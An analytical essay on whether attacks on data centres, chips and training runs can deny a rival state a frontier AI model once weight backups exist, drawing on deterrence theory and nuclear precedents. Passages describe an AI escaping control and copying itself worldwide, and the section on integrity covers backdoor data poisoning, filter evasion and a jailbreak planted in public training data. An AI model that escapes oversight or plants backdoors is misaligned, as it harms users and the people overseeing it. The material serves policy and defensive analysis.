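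Research would be harder, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. According to *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI, so 73,000 competent AI researchers would outnumber them. But AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company that has automated its research will use 35% of its computing power for experiments and another 20% to generate training data. If the owner in the example used half its surviving chips for experiments, that would be 2,500 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 870,000 for research and training at the end of 2025. The AI researchers would therefore spend much of their time waiting for results or working on problems that need little computing.

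An economy that depended on the model would be in the worst position. The owner could serve 5.7 million out of 115 million people, and would have to choose which ones. The armed forces and the companies that run the power grid would probably come first, and most businesses would lose the service. Shortages occur even without an attack. Soon after K3's launch, Kimi had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

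### Denying the use of a model that exists

An attacker who arrives after training can therefore still deny a rival most of the benefit of its model, provided the rival can't find other chips. That condition may not hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power belongs to neither OpenAI nor its closest competitors. Smaller AI companies and social networks' recommendation systems use some of it. In an emergency, a government could commandeer those chips and load a surviving copy onto them. Epoch adds that the leading companies may absorb much more of the total in the next few years, which would leave fewer spare chips outside the most obvious targets.

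Until that happens, the attacker has to deal with the rival's whole computing industry and keep it from recovering. Chips are the best target because they are hard to replace. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the most advanced manufacturing equipment. A state with influence over those companies can block replacements without using force. A state that bombed the factories would also cut off its own supply, unless it had other sources. Power for a small number of chips can be generated locally. The 5,000 chips in the example would need about 5.5 megawatts, which a few large diesel generators can supply. Restoring the full 100,000 would take a grid connection, and large transformers often take two years or more to replace.

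An attacker that wants to stop a rival from running a surviving copy has to keep cutting off new shipments of chips and strike substations again whenever the rival repairs them. A single covert act of sabotage can deny the rival a model by ruining a training run, but few governments could keep up a campaign of repeated attacks and blocked shipments without being in an open war.

If a model had spread too widely for attacks on known data centres to work, a government might consider disabling computers across whole continents. Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures in a paper for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. In the paper's scenario, an AI has escaped human control, copied itself around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. Vermeer considered only what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

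One measure against a surviving copy is the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might harm the power grid, and so the people who depend on it, more than it harms the computers. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own weapons.

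Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also unlikely to succeed completely. The internet's root name servers are the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, which would slow the AI's spread. The copies already running would remain, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

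Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs, some to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs and some to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work, but they are still speculative, and a program strong enough to win might itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that AI companies were building emergency shut-offs. Researchers still didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

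These measures would be even less suited to a state's hidden backups than to a rogue AI. Long cables pick up more of an electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so an unplugged drive in a concrete vault would probably survive. The drive doesn't need the internet either. The attacker would wreck computers and power lines across a continent, including its allies', to limit the use of a file it still couldn't destroy. Where the targets are known, Vermeer expects local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, to be better. These can work against a rival's large clusters, but probably not against 16 chips in a basement.

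### How a stored model loses its value

The attacker can also target the owner's next model, because training it requires a large cluster even if a copy of the current model survives. The owner in the example has 5,000 chips left, a twentieth of what it had before. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fast end of that range, after about nine months of progress, the owner could use its 5,000 chips to train a model as capable as the one from its old 100,000-chip run, in the same training time. At the slow end, it would have to wait about 2.7 years.

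Its rivals would be improving in the meantime. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a project that loses a year falls behind in hardware as well as in methods. A government that had saved the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, from an attack that year would now have an obsolete model. Epoch reckons that a laboratory with computing power equal to a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs on GPT-4's scale at once, and by its central estimates three companies had passed that level by the end of 2025.

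Because stored models become outdated, a saboteur who misses the window may not have lost for good. Each new generation of models opens another window, and if the attacker can stop the rival from training its next model, the surviving copies will gradually matter less. But this works only if someone else keeps making progress. If the rival was far ahead, or if it retaliates by wrecking the attacker's data centres, its stored model could remain the best in the world for years.

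Depreciation also lowers a model's value only relative to newer models. A model that can help design a dangerous virus can still do so five years later, unless governments have improved their defences. A state that wants to stop a rival from gaining an advantage may be able to wait until the old model is outdated, but one that fears a particular dangerous ability, or the escape of a system its makers can't control, has much less reason to wait.

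The main exception is a model that can do AI research by itself. Its owner could use the surviving copies to find better training methods and start an intelligence recursion on its remaining chips. The file would then be worth much more than the answers it can give today, because it might restore the lead the attack was meant to remove. Faster research would also shorten the 2.7 years or nine months in the example, which assume that research continues at its past pace.

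The AI 2027 forecast predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. If an attack spared 5% of that company's chips, they could run more than 800,000 of those copies. But that would leave nothing for experiments, which the forecast assigns 35% of the company's computing power before any attack. How far the surviving copies could get therefore depends on how much of AI research is having good ideas and how much is testing them on large clusters. The evidence from ordinary research doesn't settle this, because people have always had to do the thinking. *Counting AGIs* also mentions the possibility that progress will level off around human ability, in which case there would be no runaway lead to rebuild.

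The outcome also depends heavily on whether the attacker has a comparable model. If it does, it can run many more copies on its undamaged chips and test far more of their ideas, so the survivors would probably fall behind just as they would with an ordinary model. The exception is strongest when only one project has a model that can automate research, which is also when its rivals have the strongest motive to attack.

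## What an attack achieves at each stage of a model's life

A state that fears a rival's next model can interfere long before the model can do research. It can cut off the supply of chips, bomb the data centre during construction, or wreck the training run. The fourth step of the backup argument requires only that the attack come before the copies spread, so it does not distinguish between these attacks. But some delay the rival by years and others by a few days, and the attacker can see much more at some stages than at others. The table gives rough recovery times after a single attack.

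| Stage | What an attack destroys | Time to recover | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Factories or shipments, and so future clusters | Years for a factory; a blockade lasts as long as the attacker can keep it up | Factories and large orders, but not smuggled chips |
| Construction | Buildings, power equipment and any chips already installed | Several months to two years or more | The site's location, size and power supply |
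| Early training | The cluster and a few weeks' work at most | About three months with a spare cluster at half speed | That the chips are busy |
| Late training | The cluster and the work since the last offsite checkpoint | Up to about six weeks with the same spare cluster | The same, plus whatever spies learn about test results |
| First offsite copy of the finished model | The cluster | None, as far as having the model goes | Almost nothing |
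| Deployment | Part of the service | Days to weeks if other sites have spare chips | What the model can do, if it is on sale |
| Automated research | The computers running the AI researchers | Depends on spare chips | Perhaps how many chips are at work |

### Before any weights exist

Losing its chip supply would set a rival back furthest. Barnett calls chipmaking one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A country that lost access to the few existing factories could not quickly build its own.

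Since October 2022 the United States has carried out a peaceful version of this attack by restricting China's purchases of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. So far the restrictions seem to have done no more than delay China, since Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that it was only about six months behind. China still has the chips it bought earlier, makes its own, and gets more from smugglers. Barnett warns that smuggled chips leave no formal records, so investigators can't trace them through bank transfers or shipping documents.

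A chip embargo also holds back a rival's hospitals and banks, as well as the project the attacker fears, and it has to start years before anyone knows which project that will be.

A data centre under construction is a more specific target, and the attacker doesn't have to worry about copies because there is no model yet. Satellite images can show the construction, but not whether the owner will use the site to train a new model or to serve customers with an old one.

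Recovery depends on whether the owner can find another building. Large data centres usually take a year or two to build, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it set up 100,000 chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days in 2024. The Gulf strikes suggest that repairs can take longer. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's damaged sites were still offline, six months after the first drones hit. Amazon was still replacing equipment and promised only an update "in the coming months", according to Haranas. Money was probably not the obstacle, because the company had committed $220 billion to capital spending that year. But the sites were in a war zone, where repairs might have attracted another drone. An owner with land and electricity in a safer country could recover faster.

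### A strike during training

Training runs are easy to interrupt. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults, explains that in the standard method all the chips have to finish each step together, so one failed chip, network card or cable stalls the whole run. The developer loses whatever the chips have done since the last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the loss but takes up storage and network capacity. Barnett and Scher think large runs could be relatively easy to sabotage for as long as AI development depends on them.

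Doing lasting damage to a run is harder. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run and sends a checkpoint to another site once a week. On day 60, a missile destroys the cluster and every checkpoint in the building. The developer loses at most seven days' work, which leaves 30 to 37 days of training at the original speed. Its only other cluster runs at half that speed and needs 60 to 74 days to finish. The original cluster would have finished in 30 days, so the model is 30 to 44 days late, plus the time it takes to switch clusters.

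The general formula is

delay = *S* + (*R* + *L*) / *v* − *R*

Here *R* is the work remaining when the missile lands, in days at the original speed, and *L* is the number of days' work lost. The replacement cluster runs at a fraction *v* of the original's speed, and switching to it takes time *S*.

Weekly checkpoints keep *L* below seven, but *v* can still be very low. With a replacement cluster as fast as the original, the run in the example would finish no more than a week late, not counting the time taken to switch. With one a tenth as fast, it would finish 270 to 340 days late. An owner with no other cluster would have to wait until it could build or commandeer one. With weekly backups, how soon the owner can finish therefore depends mostly on its spare computers.

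The timing of the attack matters too. The next table keeps the half-speed replacement, leaves out the switching time, and adds a case in which the owner stores every checkpoint in the building that the missile hits.

| When the attacker strikes | Delay with weekly offsite checkpoints | Delay with no offsite checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 80 to 94 days | 100 days |
| Day 30 | 60 to 74 days | 120 days |
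| Day 60 | 30 to 44 days | 150 days |
| Day 85 | 5 to 19 days | 175 days |
| Day 90, before the finished model is copied offsite | 0 to 14 days | 180 days |
| Day 90, after the finished model is copied offsite | None | None |

An attacker gains by waiting if the owner has no offsite checkpoints, because a later strike destroys more work, but if the owner has them, an attack becomes less useful with each day of training. Once the finished weights are stored offsite, an attack may delay the owner by only a few days. An outsider can't easily tell whether an owner keeps offsite checkpoints, because satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it sends a file elsewhere once a week.

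The careful owner could also settle for a weaker model. Developers usually adjust the weights in smaller and smaller steps towards the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably, and they can start this phase early. Suppose the last offsite checkpoint dates from day 56 and the final phase takes five days at full speed. The half-speed cluster could complete it in ten days. Ignoring switching time, the owner would have a usable model on day 70, almost three weeks before the original run was due to end, but it would have trained on only about two-thirds of the planned text.

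New training methods may make interruptions even less harmful. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) split a cluster into independent groups of chips that train at their own pace while a central program reconciles their results. The system kept training when they deliberately subjected it to continual hardware failures, and in their tests the method produced models about as good as those from standard training. If the owner in the example had four equal groups at four sites and lost one on day 60, the other three would finish the remaining 30 days' work in 40 days, so the run would be ten days late, with no time lost to switching. The attacker would do better to go after the central program, so the owner would need a standby for it at another site.

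A saboteur could attack repeatedly, though Barnett and Scher leave open whether this is viable. Suppose a cyberattack stops the run once a fortnight. Each attack takes three days to clean up and destroys another three and a half days of work on average, because the owner saves a copy offsite only once a week. The run then makes seven and a half days' progress every fortnight, so a 90-day run takes 168 days. If the owner saves every day instead, the average loss falls to half a day and the run takes 120 days.

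Tabletop exercises, in which people play out an imagined crisis, have had similar results. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, reports that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's projects, and that both keep making progress, but more slowly. He had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt development. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited, and players may give up less easily than governments under real bombardment.

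### After the first copy leaves the building

The first offsite copy of a finished model matters most in the backup argument, and outsiders are unlikely to notice it being made. The transfer can be over in minutes and looks like any other encrypted traffic from a busy data centre. Once the copy exists, the strike from the example no longer delays the owner's possession of the model, but it can still keep the owner from running the model on a large scale.

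Once the model is on sale, a rival can learn far more about it, because foreign officials can buy a subscription and test what it can do. But by then the model may be running at dozens of sites, many in countries outside the dispute, and an attack on one region mainly harms the people who use the service there. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could mostly move to other regions, though they may not always find room. Justin Copie, who runs Innovative Solutions, an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

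An attacker can see hardware years in advance, but it can test the model only after the model has become very hard to destroy. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, the attacker may never get to test it and will have to rely on spies.

Rivals fear the automated research stage most. An attack at this stage can stop the computers that run the AI researchers. If there are backups, the weights and the discoveries survive, since a better training method may be only a few pages of code and notes. The owner can resume as soon as it has enough chips.

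Forecasts of voluntary slowdowns give some idea of how much time an attack could gain at this stage. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company was delaying a large training run by at least six weeks, about as long as the worst delay in the example. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The model's median estimate was that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A missile strike would hurt the owner more than a voluntary delay does, since Anthropic can still use its chips for other work during its delay. But the estimate suggests that interrupting one training run does little to slow a company that keeps most of its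 computers and staff.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. If they did this for every new model from January 2027, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches a similar result, but it uses the same forecasting model, so it is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock attribute the short delay to the company continuing to use the best model it has already put to work, which is only slightly behind the new one.

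If a saboteur knocked out each new model for two months, the owner would go back to the previous model, which also has backups. Even if every attack succeeded, the saboteur would gain only about four months by these estimates. Attacks that also destroyed a large share of the chips would gain more, because the older model needs those chips too.

### Flaws that every backup copies

An attack can destroy data or otherwise make it unavailable when people need it, or it can secretly change the data. Computer security specialists call the first a loss of availability and the second a loss of integrity. Backups protect availability but not integrity, because every copy of a flawed model has the same flaw.

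Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attacks of this kind into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it receives a particular cue and then does something harmful, such as writing software with security holes.

A saboteur faces a trade-off between damaging the model and avoiding detection. A flaw that makes the model much worse will probably show up in the tests that developers run throughout training. Crude changes to the weights are especially easy to spot, according to Banerjee and Aarne, because the model's error rate suddenly jumps compared with the records from earlier checkpoints. A good backdoor is much harder to find and can make the model untrustworthy, but it still leaves the rival with a highly capable model.

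An attacker may not need to break into the developer's network, because much of the training text comes from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough regardless of model size, though applying this result to frontier models, which are far larger, is an extrapolation. In a real case from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The planted text gave users a way to get round the model's safety rules.

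Developers filter their training data, but a filter would have to catch almost all of the poisoned text to stop this attack. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that the 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is about three tokens in every million in a training set of 100 trillion. But an outsider can't control which documents the developer collects or what the model learns from them. An attacker who wants a precise effect would probably need an insider with access to the smaller, private datasets that developers use in the later stages of training.

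Developers can sign their checkpoints by attaching a code calculated from the contents, so that any later change is obvious. This stops an intruder from quietly replacing a good file with a poisoned one and lets the owner confirm that ten backups are identical, but a signature can't show that the original was clean. Checking a model during training is harder because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare against.

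Tests for backdoors are not yet reliable. Banerjee and Aarne think that questioning a model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Examining the model's internal workings can often work better, but this is expensive for a model with a trillion parameters, and an attacker can design the backdoor to evade this kind of examination. Some recent poisoning methods got past an AI judge even when researchers had told it exactly what to look for.

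If the developer does find a flaw, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint, as MIRI expects developers to do after sabotage. The delay depends on when the flaw entered, when the developer finds it, and how long the developer keeps old checkpoints. Suppose a flaw enters the 90-day run on day 20 and the developer finds it on day 75. If the developer has kept every weekly checkpoint, it can restart from day 14 and finish 61 days late on the same cluster. If it has kept only the last four, they all contain the flaw, so it has to start over and finish 75 days late. Either delay is longer than the one from the missile strike on day 60, even though the cluster is undamaged.

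Keeping the old checkpoints is cheap. Thirteen full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up about 170 terabytes, which would cost around $4,000 a month in ordinary cloud storage. But the developer also has to know when the flaw entered in order to choose a checkpoint from before it. If the training data was poisoned from the start, there may be no clean checkpoint, and the developer has to find the malicious documents before retraining the model. Banerjee and Aarne list finding those documents as an open problem, even when the developer already knows what the backdoor does.

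A saboteur who corrupts one model might also affect the next generation without another break-in, because AI companies increasingly train new models on text written by older ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on hidden loyalties this way. In some experiments, a model has passed a trait to another through seemingly unrelated text, but only when both came from the same base model.

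Delaney suggests that China might make the United States stop trusting its own models for sensitive military work merely by claiming to have planted backdoors in them, even if it had planted none. China could make this claim long after the United States had copied the models to dozens of sites, so this tactic is an exception to the rule that denial must come before copying, though probably a modest one. The United States might disregard the claim, or use the suspect models only in isolation and under constant monitoring, which would lose some of their value but keep much of the rest.

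Poisoning public data can also hurt the attacker, whose own companies may collect the same documents. A state that worries about a rival losing control of a superintelligence also has good reason not to make that system less predictable.

### Delay, red lines and the point of no return

MIRI concludes that MAIM is unlikely to deter anyone because of the weaknesses of sabotage. It notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A similar attack on AI hardware would have to work against different kinds of chips and several operators, any of whom could limit the damage by switching off the power. MIRI expects such an attack to slow a project down, and doubts that this prospect would stop a government that believes superintelligence will determine who dominates the world.

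MIRI also thinks an intelligence recursion is the wrong place for a red line, meaning the point at which a rival's progress would trigger an attack. AI already helps with AI research and does a little more of it with each new model, so there may be no obvious moment when the line is crossed. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, a rival would have almost no margin for error. MIRI would rather draw red lines much earlier, around the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because both are easier to monitor. It accepts that this would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

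Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave a recursion as an example of a project worth stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could protect its fragile hardware only by diverting money and time from the race. They expect a recursion to leave rivals time to act. If it doesn't, they say the inspections that MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines. They also don't think the lines have to be exact. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

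The two sides disagree less about sabotage than this exchange suggests. Neither expects an attack to stop a rival permanently, and Hendrycks and Khoja want only "some years" of delay. But an attack on a training run won't cause a delay that long if the owner has offsite checkpoints and a decent spare cluster. In the example, if only 5% of the owner's computing power survived the strike on day 60, the run would finish about a year and a half to two years late (570 to 710 days). To gain that much time, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's large clusters and then block the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja's threat therefore depends on the same hardware that MIRI wants to put red lines around, and the two sides differ mainly over how early a state should act.

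MIRI has the better argument about a recursion, at least where there are backups. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years is a forecast, because nobody has yet observed a recursion. Even if the estimate is right, that would be enough time to attack the computers but probably not to destroy every copy of the models.

Red lines around hardware become less effective as training methods improve. Barnett's range has the number of chips needed to train a given model falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or in just over a year at the fast end. A thousand chips are much easier to hide than 100,000, so a limit on large data centres would have to become stricter every year to keep the same model out of reach. Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain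 AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research.

Barnett also doubts that anyone could identify the last safe moment to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a new model will be able to do before developers train it, or how to measure whether a system could set off a runaway process of AI research. Governments might find out only afterwards that they had passed the point of no return. Barnett classes a breakdown in chip monitoring as reversible, the spread of hardware to unknown places as difficult to reverse, and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, in large part because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

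Barnett advises acting early, without waiting for clearer signs of danger. This fits the example, in which a careful owner has less to lose with every day of training. But the advice is mainly for governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and require companies to report what their models can do. If the danger turns out to be smaller than governments feared, they will have lost relatively little by taking these measures and can relax them later. They would lose more by launching a missile strike on a half-built data centre, and they couldn't undo it.

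## Why a closing window creates pressure to strike early

A government that fears a rival's AI project usually has good reasons to wait. The project may fail, the model may turn out to be harmless, and spies may learn more in the meantime. But if the model will be almost impossible to destroy once its owner has copied it, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act.

Political scientists have long studied this kind of pressure, mostly in cases involving rising powers and nuclear weapons. They call an attack preventive if it is meant to keep a rival from growing stronger, and pre-emptive if a state launches it because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually isn't.

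### Promises that nobody can enforce

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) tries to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. One explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

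In Fearon's model, one state is about to become stronger. Its neighbour will then have worse chances in a war, so the rising state will be able to demand more from it. The rising state can promise today that it won't, and may mean it, but no world government exists to enforce the promise, and both states know that the rising state will be tempted to break it. If the neighbour expects its loss of power to be large compared with the damage a war would do, it does better to attack at once.

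According to Fearon, the neighbour attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Germany's leaders were willing to risk a huge war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed much harder in the Balkans, and Germany would have had little reason to trust a promise to hold back once Russia was strong enough to ignore it. The attack doesn't require a misunderstanding, because in the model each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

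Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the condition. Suppose that a war would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the two states are disputing, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

For example, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the rising state has a 30% chance of winning now but will have an 80% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of the remaining four-fifths, or 56% of the total. If it waits, the rising state could get 64% by fighting (80% of four-fifths) and won't settle for less. That leaves 36% for the declining state, so it fights now. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 50%, the declining state could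 expect 60% from waiting and would not attack. When war destroys a fifth of the total, the declining state does better by fighting now if the rising state's chance of winning will grow by more than 25 percentage points.

Powell finds that the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A slowly rising state can make concessions for years while it is still weak, which gives its neighbour something to lose by fighting, but a state about to leap ahead doesn't have those years. An intelligence recursion would be such a leap if it went as fast as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war.

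Delaney considers how the United States might make a believable promise to China by writing it into the specifications of American AI systems. The specifications would forbid the systems to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that this would be enough. The American government may not want to constrain itself, and it is hard to think of anything it could do beforehand that would still bind it once no other country could pressure it.

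Fearon mentions another way out, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. In earlier centuries, a European power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take some too. Model weights are easier to share than provinces because the owner keeps its own copy. But a rival with far fewer chips would still be behind, and a government that thinks a model is dangerous has good reason not to share it with anyone.

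### When a strike is worth its cost

A rougher calculation makes it easier to see the effect of backups. An attack is worthwhile if

*s* × *L* > *C*

Here *s* is the chance that the attack prevents the shift in power, *L* is the loss the attacker fears if the shift happens, and *C* is the loss from attacking itself, including the risk of retaliation.

Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 30, in arbitrary units. Before the owner has made any backups, *s* is 0.6, so an attack has an expected benefit of 60, twice *C*. Once the owner has copies in several countries, *s* falls to 0.1 and the expected benefit to 10, a third of *C*. (The remaining 0.1 allows for a weakness that all the backups share, or for an attack that destroys nearly all of the owner's chips.) The attacker fears the model as much as before, but an attack is no longer worthwhile because *s* has fallen below 0.3, the point at which the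 expected benefit equals *C*.

All three numbers are the attacker's own estimates, so backups it doesn't know about won't discourage it. An owner that sends a checkpoint abroad every week may have brought the true value of *s* down to 0.1 long before training ends. If the attacker still believes it is 0.6, it may launch a strike that does great harm to both countries and achieves little. An owner that wants its backups to deter an attack therefore has to let the rival know they exist, though not where they are.

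The attacker may also doubt that the project is dangerous at all. If *p* is the probability that it is, the condition becomes

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

The table shows how sure the attacker has to be before an attack is worthwhile. *L* is 100 throughout, and the other values are only for illustration.

| Attack | *s* | *C* | Lowest *p* at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike before there are backups | 0.6 | 30 | 50% |
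| A more effective missile strike | 0.9 | 30 | 33% |
| Missile strike after there are backups | 0.1 | 30 | Never |
| Cyberattack before there are backups | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |
| Cyberattack after there are backups | 0.05 | 2 | 40% |

In this example, backups rule out the missile strike but not the cyberattack, which fits Mueller's warning that an attacker has little reason to hold back when it has almost nothing to lose by trying. A government would also need much less evidence to launch the cyberattack. It might try to wreck a training run if it were only 10% sure, even if it would want to be at least 50% sure before firing missiles.

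*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines the same problem for arms programmes. If everyone can see a state's military investments, its model predicts peace, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investments that would upset the balance. If a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to surprise its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. The first two rows of the table show the same pattern, with a better weapon lowering the standard of proof for using it. Their historical example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

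An AI project's future capabilities are easier to hide than those of most arms programmes, because satellite images of a data centre don't show what the model inside will be able to do.

### When nobody knows the deadline

The attacker has to guess when the copies will leave the building, so if it waits, it may strike too late. If it knew exactly when they would leave, it could wait until just before then and use the time to gather evidence.

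Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 70% chance that the project is dangerous, and expects a spy to settle the question in month 10. *s*, *L* and *C* have the same values as for the missile strike in the first example. If the attacker knows that the owner will make its first backup in month 12, it should wait for the spy. It will then attack only if the project is dangerous, for an expected gain of 70% × (60 − 30) = 21. Attacking in month 6 would bring an expected gain of only (70% × 60) − 30 = 12, because the attacker loses the 30 even if the project is harmless.

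Now suppose that the backup is equally likely to come at any time between months 6 and 18. The average date is still month 12, but by month 10 there is a one-in-three chance that the copies already exist, so *s* has fallen to 0.43.

| What the attacker knows about the first backup | Gain from striking in month 6 | Gain from waiting for the spy |
|---|---|---|
| It will come in month 12 | 12 | 21 |
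| It will come between months 6 and 18 | 12 | 9 |

When the deadline is uncertain, the attacker does better to strike in month 6, four months before it would learn whether the project is harmless. There is then a 30% chance that the project it attacks is harmless. If inspectors or spies could settle the question by month 6, the attacker could expect a gain of 21 whatever the deadline, and it would leave a harmless project alone.

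*Peaceful Uncertainty*, by contrast, argues that models of commitment problems predict too many wars because states in these models know about shifts in power in advance. Real states have to estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities, and when the model includes this uncertainty, wars become less common, though they don't disappear.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government that is unsure whether a rival's model will change the balance of power has a reason to wait. If the attacker in the example thought there was only a 40% chance that the project was dangerous, striking in month 6 would bring an expected loss of 6, while waiting would bring an expected gain of about 5. A government has a reason to hurry if it has already decided that the model will change the balance of power and is unsure only about when the copies will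 spread.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the best historical test of this reasoning, because governments have several times considered destroying one before it produced a bomb.

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants, with options ranging from sabotage to air strikes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed this history from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded that an attack would put the plants out of action for perhaps four or five years at best. American intelligence couldn't be sure of having found them all, and China would still have its scientists,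 some of whom had trained in the Soviet Union. Johnson also expected a Chinese bomb to do little to change the balance of power. In the strike condition, *s* was doubtful and *L* was modest, while *C* included a possible war with China. That September the president's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack.

American officials had less time than they thought. In late August 1964, an American intelligence estimate said China probably wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant they believed wasn't ready. A government that had planned to strike at the last safe moment would have missed it. Relations later improved despite the bomb, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

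Israel had a clearer deadline in Iraq. France was building a research reactor called Osirak near Baghdad, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. The Israeli government expected the reactor to start up within months and wanted to act before then, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. Iraq still had its expertise and about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel that France had already delivered.

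Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it greatly expanded its secret work on enriching uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the attack turned a vague interest in the bomb into a determined effort to build one. In 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to make a weapon from the surviving French fuel and some Soviet fuel. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Historians still disagree about whether the attack on the reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb at all.

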